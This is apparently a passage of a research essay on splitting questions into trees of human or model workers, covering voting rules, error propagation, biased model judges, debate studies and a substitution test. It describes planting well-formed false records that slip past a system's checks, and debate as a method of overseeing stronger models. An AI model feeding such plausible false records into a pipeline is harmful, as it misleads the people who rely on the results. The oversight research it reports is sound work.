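For a million-step puzzle and p = 99.9%, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of success. A lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

The same rule would improve the small tree. If each worker is right 90% of the time, requiring a lead of two makes the four-node tree right 95% of the time and uses an average of 2.4 votes per node. The fixed vote of three uses more votes and makes the tree right only 89% of the time, because it stops after a 2–1 split, when the result is still doubtful.

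MAKER also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Around 10% of replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted replies, and keeping them led to more steps where the first two votes were both wrong. An odd format was often a sign of confused reasoning. Discarding a reply makes sense when a replacement costs a fraction of a cent, but not when the reply took a person 15 minutes to write.

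The formula does not allow for shared errors, and a very small number would have defeated the system. If the model gave a particular wrong answer more often than the right one at one step in a million, more votes would only make that wrong answer more likely to win. The chance of encountering no such step would be about 35%, however large a lead the program required.

To check for shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 random steps twice and found none that was wrong both times. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a test of that size could miss shared errors that affect up to about three steps in 10,000, or some 300 in the whole puzzle. The full run, which is better evidence, had more steps with two wrong first votes than there would be if errors were independent, so some errors were shared, but the right answer still won every time.

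One step took 18 votes. In the wrong replies that the researchers printed, the model had read one of the stacks upside down and moved disk 13 when it should have moved disk 2. The model had to give the new position as well as the move, and two of these replies chose the same wrong move but described different positions after it. The program therefore counted them as votes for different answers.

The run produced no errors, but the puzzle was unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to decide how to divide the problem. Each worker needs only the current position and the previous move, so no important detail can get lost between steps. Each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can compare answers character by character. Because the researchers knew all the right answers, they could measure the error rate and choose the lead before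 paying for the full run.

The question "What else changed at the hospital?" has almost none of these properties. Two correct reports might not share a sentence, so a program would need some way to decide whether they agree. And if the root worker never asks the question, voting won't reveal that it is missing.

In a preliminary test, the researchers did let models choose the decomposition and vote on it. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of the six-digit ones. This test extends the method to breaking up a problem, but only in arithmetic, where the right way to do so is well known.

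### Right answers to the wrong subquestion

When models write the subquestions, much of the error can come from how they split the question. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) tested a main model that split questions into parts. A second model, the searcher, looked for the answer to each part in Wikipedia. A third model, the same in every test, wrote the final answer from the subquestions and the searcher's reports.

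In one example, the system had to name the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With a strong main model, it asked for Hugh's father, then for the father's mother, and correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie. With a weak main model, it asked for Hugh's mother instead. The searcher correctly returned Anne Livingstone, the main model asked about her parents, and the system wrongly answered Helenor Hay. Having ten searchers vote on each subquestion would not have caught this mistake, because the main model had chosen the wrong subquestion.

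Across 3,869 questions, replacing the weakest main model with the strongest raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Replacing the weakest searcher with the strongest then added only 2.6 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that dividing the question is the bottleneck, but their other results suggest a smaller difference between dividing and searching.

| Main model | Searcher | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
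| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |

With Qwen3-14B, upgrading the main model added 4.4 points, and then upgrading the searcher added another 4.3. The main model also read the reports and decided when to stop, so its advantage may not come entirely from better subquestions. Still, upgrading the searcher never added more than about four points, while the largest gain from upgrading the main model was nearly three times that.

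The small searcher's specific weakness was that it almost never searched a second time. It did so in only 11 of 6,348 attempts, compared with 40% of attempts for a stronger model. Voting across repeated attempts would hardly correct this, because nearly all of them would omit the second search. Training the small model on examples where a second search had been necessary raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 41.8%, level with the much larger searcher.

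### Errors that pass from node to node

In a chain of dependent steps, one wrong answer can make later steps wrong too. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied this with 40 invented cases of value added tax on cross-border sales. Each case needed five decisions: the type of goods, the country whose rules apply, the tax rate, any exemption, and whether the seller or the buyer accounts for the tax. Santos uses the product of the five steps' accuracies only as a reference point, because actual accuracy is higher when errors fall on the same hard cases, and lower when they are spread out or arise when work passes between workers.

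A check that triggers a retry changes a step's accuracy from p to:

accuracy after retry = p + (1 − p)q

Here q is the share of wrong answers that the check both catches and fixes. If each of four nodes is right 90% of the time and q is 0.5, each node's accuracy rises to 95% and the tree's to 81%. Even unlimited votes could do no better than this if the voters shared half their errors.

Santos tested that limit by planting one wrong record in each case. The record had the correct format and cited a plausible rule. The table shows results for one model making all five decisions and for several copies of it splitting the same decisions.

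| Workers | Accuracy | Runs where the first error was the country | Runs where the first error was who accounts for the tax | Accuracy with a planted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 23 of 200 | 33 of 200 | 40.5% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 0 of 200 | 19 of 200 | 34.5% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 7 of 200 | 17 of 200 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 77.0% | 6 of 200 | 39 of 200 | 31.0% |

Splitting the work reduced early mistakes about the country, but with five workers errors built up at the last decision, which depends on all the others. The apparent advantage of two or three workers is only suggestive, because none of the main comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

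The planted record had a much clearer effect, lowering accuracy in every arrangement. Most of the runs that passed the system's own checks were still wrong. Retries replaced the planted record in about 78% of cases, but often too late or with another wrong record. The system handled lost connections and timeouts far better because it could detect them, so a well-formed wrong answer from a child node is a greater risk to its parent than no answer.

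Information can also be lost without any worker stating something false. For example, in 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The models summarised short sections, then summarised those summaries, and continued until one remained. The final summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. A worker summarising chapter 2 can't know that a minor detail will explain the ending. If the worker leaves it out, workers higher up the tree can't restore it from the summary alone.

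*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) measured how many facts were lost in a two-level tree. A small Google model described each screen a person used on a website, and a trained copy inferred from the descriptions what the person wanted. The descriptions left out 16% of the relevant facts, and the final step dropped 18% of the rest, so about 31% were missing at the end. If four levels each lost 16%, only about half the facts would reach the root.

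The two-level tree still scored higher than the same model working on all the screens at once, 0.75 against 0.66 on a combined measure of completeness and accuracy. About 0.04 of the tree's score came from letting each worker see the screens before and after its own. When a tree loses information, showing each worker a little more context can therefore help more than adding voters, who would all work from the same incomplete view.

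### Which repair suits which error

A designer can often identify the kind of error by rerunning a node, first with the same worker and then with a different one.

| What the reruns show | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same worker gives different answers | Random error | More votes |
| The same worker repeats its answer, but other workers disagree | The worker's own bias | Another model or a person, or more training |
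| All workers agree, but a record or calculation contradicts them | Shared error | A checker with its own evidence |
| The answer fits the subquestion but not what the parent needs | A bad subquestion | Better wording or a stronger parent |
| The answer omits something the parent needs | Too little context | More material for the child |

Extra votes help most at the weakest node. Suppose three nodes are right 95% of the time and one is right 70% of the time, so the tree is right 60% of the time. Six extra independent calls would raise the tree to 68% if they were used to put three voters at each strong node, and to 75% if they all went to the weak node. If reruns of the weak node always return the same wrong answer, the extra calls add nothing. A paraphrase ensemble, which words the question differently in each call, is then worth trying because the error may come from one particular wording.

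Other models can help if the designer weights their votes properly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer did not always win the vote. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, since models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one must also have contributed.

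Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got a better result by learning how much weight to give each model. Fifteen models gave probabilities for events on a prediction market, and Douven fitted a simple weighting formula to 160 past questions. On 94 later questions, the formula beat every individual model and every simple average. Even models with similar errors therefore differ in useful ways, but a designer needs scored answers to learn how they differ. In a tree, collecting those answers is practical only for a type of subquestion that comes up many times.

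A checker can correct an error that every voter makes, unless it makes the same error, as models acting as checkers often do. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes were similar to the judge's received higher marks, even after adjustment for their accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of inflation, which occurs because a judge that gives a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct.

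The best checker tests an answer against a calculation or a source instead of giving another opinion. A program can add up the monthly totals behind the 31-day average, and a person can open the hospital's announcements. Find-Fix-Verify at least gave the checking to people who had not written the text. Checking only the format would have let Santos's planted records through.

If all the workers answer a subquestion correctly and the root is still wrong, the designer should look at the parent. Asking a stronger model to write the subquestions may help, as it did with the search agents. Before sending a subquestion, the parent can also state how it will use the answer. At Hospital A, writing "subtract this from last year's average" beside the subquestion would remind the root worker to ask for the same definition of waiting time in both years.

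## Testing whether a change of worker changes the conclusion

Replacing people with models can change a tree's accuracy without changing what a researcher should conclude from it. It can also change any one of three conclusions without changing the others: the root answer to one question, whether a tree beats working without one, and which of two tree designs is better.

### The same verdict at different levels

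In an invented example, people and models answer the same yes-or-no questions, first directly and then with a tree.

| Workers | Without the tree | With the tree | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Models | 70% | 73% | 3 |

The tree helps people four times as much as models, but testing either group leads to the same conclusion, that using the tree is better than not using it. If the models had scored 68% with the tree instead of 73%, they would have done two points worse than without it. A researcher who had tested only people would then recommend a tree that lowers models' scores.

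The difference between the two gains is the interaction between worker and design:

interaction = (models with tree − models without) − (people with tree − people without)

The interaction is −9 points in the table and −14 after the change. The verdict reverses only if the gains have opposite signs, so a large interaction doesn't necessarily reverse it.

We can infer little about any single root answer from these averages. With accuracies of 62% and 73%, the people's tree and the models' tree could give different answers to as few as 11% of the questions or as many as 65%. Someone who only wants to know whether one booking rule worked at Hospital A should care more about how often the answers differ than about the averages.

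To compare two tree designs, the researcher replaces the control with the second tree. One tree might have three large nodes and the other twelve small ones. People with 90 seconds per node might do better with the small nodes, while a reasoning model might do better with the large ones, because a tree with fewer nodes has fewer places for details to get lost.

### The substitution test

The substitution test runs one tree with two kinds of worker and compares the root answers.

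1. Fix the tree by saving its subquestions, the material for each node, the answer formats and the rule for recomposition.
2. Swap the worker at one type of node, such as the nodes that read records, and keep every other worker the same.
3. Run each version at least twice on every question, using new people for each human run. Run the control without the tree too.
4. Count the root answers that differ between the versions, and subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of one version.
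5. Trace each changed root answer to the first node that received the same input in both versions but returned a different answer. Put the original answer back and rerun the nodes above it.
6. Estimate the interaction between worker and design.

For step 4, suppose the two versions disagree on 18 of 50 yes-or-no questions. Two runs with models disagree on 4, and two runs with people disagree on 10. Those baselines average 7, so the swap accounts for about 11 changed answers, or 22% of the questions.

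Keeping the tree the same when changing workers matters because a wrong root answer could come from a bad decomposition or from bad work on a good one. For this reason, *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) holds the decomposition fixed while it compares ways of carrying out the subtasks. But some parent workers write each subquestion after reading the previous answer, so a new child worker can change the questions that follow. The researcher can reuse the subquestions from an earlier run, which tests the children alone, or let the subquestions change and count everything after the first difference as a consequence of that difference.

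Step 6 needs care when only some nodes change workers. If people read the records and a model does the recomposition, comparing that tree with people working alone measures the model's help as well as the effect of decomposition. To isolate the effect of decomposition, a researcher should also run a version in which people do every node.

Tracing a wrong verdict to its source depends on good records. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into narrow questions for small models and combines the answers with ordinary code. The system saves the exact text supplied for each question and the label the model returned. When the final verdict is wrong, another model works backwards through the code to find which labels would have had to differ for the verdict to be correct.

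Poor records can make a change of worker look more important than it was. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a weak model appeared to gain up to 32 percentage points after discussing its verdicts with a stronger one. But the program recorded any first reply it couldn't read as answer A and didn't keep the raw replies. Some of the gain may therefore have come from more readable replies rather than better judgment, and checking this would require rerunning the experiment.

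### How many trees the test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size I at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions is about:

n = 7.84 × V ÷ I²

V measures how much the result varies from question to question. If each of the four conditions gets its own questions, V is the sum of a(1 − a) over the four accuracies, or about 0.9 in the invented example. Using the same questions in every condition reduces V. The last column below assumes that, for each kind of worker, the tree turns 20% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and that these changes are unrelated between people and models. V is then about 0.4.

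| Interaction | Questions per condition, all different | Questions per condition, same in all four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2,820 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 710 | 310 |
| 20 points | 180 | 80 |

Each question in a tree condition needs a whole tree. At 90 seconds a node, people would need 155 hours to complete 310 trees of 20 nodes, before any repeats. Ought's 2020 experiment had 49 trees. With that many for each kind of worker, a researcher could reliably detect only interactions of about 25 points or more if the questions were the same, and 38 or more if they were different.

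Showing that the conclusion reverses can take far more questions than detecting an interaction. In the changed example, about 160 shared questions would be enough to detect the 14-point interaction, but showing that the tree lowers models' scores by two points would take about 3,900. A researcher with a few hundred trees can often tell that a tree helps people more than models without knowing whether it helps models at all.

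### People and models as judges of debates

The closest large tests with both human and language-model workers come from research on debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the last two studies, "without help"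 refers to the judges' answers before the debate.

| Study | Judge | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52% | 71% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 49% | 58% |
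| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | – | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | – | 79% |

In the first two studies, debate beat consultancy for both human and model judges. In Khan and colleagues' results, debate added 28 points for each kind of judge. However, the human judges were a selected group of 21 who remained after training and a test phase.

The effect of one smaller design choice, letting the judge question the debaters, did depend on the judge. It made no difference to human judges' accuracy but lowered model judges' accuracy.

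Human and GPT-4o judges agreed on the method but often disagreed about individual claims. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, yet they gave the same verdict on only 67.9% of the claims. They would have agreed on 58% if their errors had been independent, so they shared some mistakes, but swapping one for the other still changed about a third of the verdicts.

The apparent reversal between people and models in Carro and colleagues' results is hard to interpret. The people in the debate group began at 41% accuracy, ten points below the consultancy group. On two-option questions, some of their rise could be a drift back towards 50%. The two models in the table began near 85%, with little room to improve. One improved, and the other's decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Combining several judges' answers by weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 46%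 to 65%, but no method of combining answers significantly improved the models' group accuracy.

Swapping one model for another can also change the conclusion. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested four model judges on nine tasks, without any human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, and that ranking held when the judge changed. But on text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, whether debate beat answering directly depended on the judge. The weakest judge and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater, did better answering directly, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference.

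Changing the debaters can matter as much as changing the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after human consultancy. When AI did the arguing, they were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, so debate's advantage disappeared. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did. Khan and colleagues later found an advantage for debate with stronger AI debaters, so the earlier result probably reflected those particular models' skill.

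A debate judge is only roughly comparable to a worker at a node, because she reads the whole exchange and the worker sees one bounded piece of the problem. Khan and colleagues point out that the original proposal for debate was stricter, requiring the judge to assess only one component. A judge also asks no subquestions that another worker has to interpret, and no later node depends on her answer. She most resembles a root worker with two child answers that always conflict, so debate provides evidence about how people and models weigh answers, but very little about wording, false premises or memory.

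The studies are also too small to show whether most interactions exist. Rahman and colleagues compared judges who held mainstream views about COVID-19 with sceptics. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 for the sceptics, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.13). With 896 sessions in four groups, the smallest detectable interaction under the formula is about 18 points, well above the observed difference of 10.5.

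### Changing the model inside a tree

Early work on trees of model calls tested whether splitting a question helped, without changing the worker. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested one Anthropic model of the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 questions. In factored decomposition, the model answered each subquestion in a separate context. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered all the subquestions in a single context.

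| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy lost when the prompt was biased |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after examples | 79.7% | 10.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 3.6 points |

Separate contexts reduced much of the influence of biasing features such as a suggested answer, but accuracy was about four points lower than with ordinary reasoning. The final answer also depended more on the written steps. Planting a mistake in them changed the answer 33.6% of the time with factored decomposition and 9.6% with ordinary reasoning. Factored decomposition was more accurate than direct answers but less accurate than ordinary reasoning without a tree, so whether it appears to improve accuracy depends on the control.

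*Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in a broader comparison of methods, all with GPT-4o-mini. On school mathematics, the model scored 33% when answering directly, 93% when reasoning step by step in a single call, and 91% or 92% when it planned separate subtasks and carried them out. Decomposition therefore did much better than direct answering but no better than step-by-step reasoning. The best method also varied by task: step-by-step reasoning for school mathematics, a linear plan for harder mathematics, alternating between planning and acting for programming, and a branching plan for questions that combine several facts. Because the comparison used only one worker, it cannot show whether this ranking would hold for others. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) suggests that it often would not, since the strongest of its planning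 patterns differed across combinations of benchmark and model.

Mazza and Levi provide the closest parallel to the invented example. Across four tasks, decomposition raised their weakest model's average from 63% with the best undivided prompt to 83%, and their strongest model's from 89% to about 92%. Both models did better with decomposition, but the weaker one gained far more. The system built a new decomposition for each model, usually with more questions for weaker ones, so the study did not test different models on the same tree. On a task about auditing coaching messages, the system's search for a decomposition for the strongest model ended with a single question, which left the task undivided.

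They also ran a stricter test, giving the decompositions built for the weakest model to five other models without changes. Decomposition helped in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The exception was Qwen3-235B, which fell from 90% to 86% when checking agents' plans. The same decomposition raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 33 points on that task. The task had 163 examples, including those used for training, so Qwen3-235B's four-point drop amounts to six examples at most and may be chance.

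Which nodes deserve the stronger worker depends on the task. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, swapped weak and strong models between a planner, which divides the task, and an executor, which carries it out. On financial questions, two weak models scored 28.7%. A strong planner with a weak executor scored 20.0%, a weak planner with a strong executor 60.0%, and two strong models 57.3%. Averaging over both possible partners gives the effect of each upgrade:

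planner: [(20.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 60.0)] ÷ 2 = −5.7

executor: [(60.0 − 28.7) + (57.3 − 20.0)] ÷ 2 = 34.3

On a clinical benchmark, upgrading the planner added 29 points, while upgrading the executor added only 3. In mathematics, however, Liu and colleagues found that a larger executor helped more than a larger planner. Cai and colleagues found the opposite with search agents, but their result seems to reflect their task rather than trees in general.

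Jiang and colleagues also found a case in which the better design depended on the worker. They added a verifier, which criticises the plan before the executor starts, and kept the executor the same throughout. When GLM-5.1 planned and GPT-5.4 verified, adding the verifier raised accuracy on a tool-use benchmark from 69.9% to 83.8%. When the two models switched roles, it lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 75.3%. A researcher who had tried only one arrangement would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. This was a pilot on one benchmark, though a verifier also helped in a smaller test on financial questions.

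### When each difference reaches the root

None of these studies replaces people with models at every node of a tree. The GPT-5-mini delegation experiment came closer, but it gave people only some of the nodes. The conditions below therefore combine measurements on parts of trees with inferences about whole trees. In each condition, a difference between workers changes the conclusion about decomposition only if it affects the tree and the control unequally.

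**Wording.** A shift in one child answer can change the root answer when the result is close to a threshold. If leading wording moves one of Hospital A's averages by three days, the measured fall shrinks from nine days to six. The answer to "Did waits fall?" is still yes, but the answer to "Did they fall by at least a week?" changes to no. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured how well separate contexts reduce the effect of a slanted root question, but only for one old model. We can only infer whether people at the nodes would benefit as much. The protection fails for either worker if the parent copies the slant into its subquestions.

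A worker's skill at spotting false premises matters only if the tree contains them and the worker can object. Suppose 13% of subquestions have a false premise and one kind of worker catches 20 percentage points more of them than another. In a tree of ten independent subquestions, the less skilled kind would make at least one extra mistake about 23% of the time. Some of those mistakes would not affect the root answer, because another child node supplies the right facts or the parent doesn't use the mistaken answer. All of this is inferred, since researchers have measured how often workers object but not how this affects the root answer.

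**Reasoning.** Differences in how well workers reason affect results more at large nodes than at small ones. Liu and colleagues measured the effect at large nodes. One model divided all the problems, and executors trained to reason beat ordinary ones at every size they tried. Mazza and Levi measured something close to the effect at small nodes. Dividing the task shrank the gap between their weakest and strongest models from 26 points to 9, but they had switched reasoning off, so their result concerns general ability. Small nodes may narrow the gap between people and reasoning models too, but this is an inference. A worker who reasons well may also need no tree, which would change the conclusion about whether decomposition helps, even if every root answer stayed right.

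How a worker weighs child answers matters when the answers conflict with one another or with the worker's beliefs, and the worker cannot check them. If code recombines the answers, as in Mazza and Levi's system, changing the worker makes no difference at that step. The debate studies measured the effect of changing the judge, but applying their results to a parent node is an inference. Carro and colleagues also found that, in panels of similar model judges, correct minorities gave up their answers more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, so a parent's response to disagreement may depend on which other workers are in the tree.

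**Confidence.** A worker's poor calibration can affect the root answer only if the parent sees its confidence or a rule in the tree uses it, for example to weight votes, send nodes elsewhere or stop early. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judges' verdicts held with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Their model judges were overconfident, so the same threshold would probably discard too few of a model's errors. This is an inference from their results to trees, and newer models may be better calibrated.

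A person's memory of other nodes can affect the root answer only if she works on more than one node of the same tree or has already seen the question. Giving each person one node per tree stops her from carrying information between nodes, and using a fresh call for each node does the same for a model. Memory mainly threatens comparisons between designs. If the same people use design A in the morning and design B in the afternoon, practice may make B look better, and facts remembered from A may make B's context limit look harmless. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning different people to each design. No one has measured how people's memory of other nodes affects root answers.
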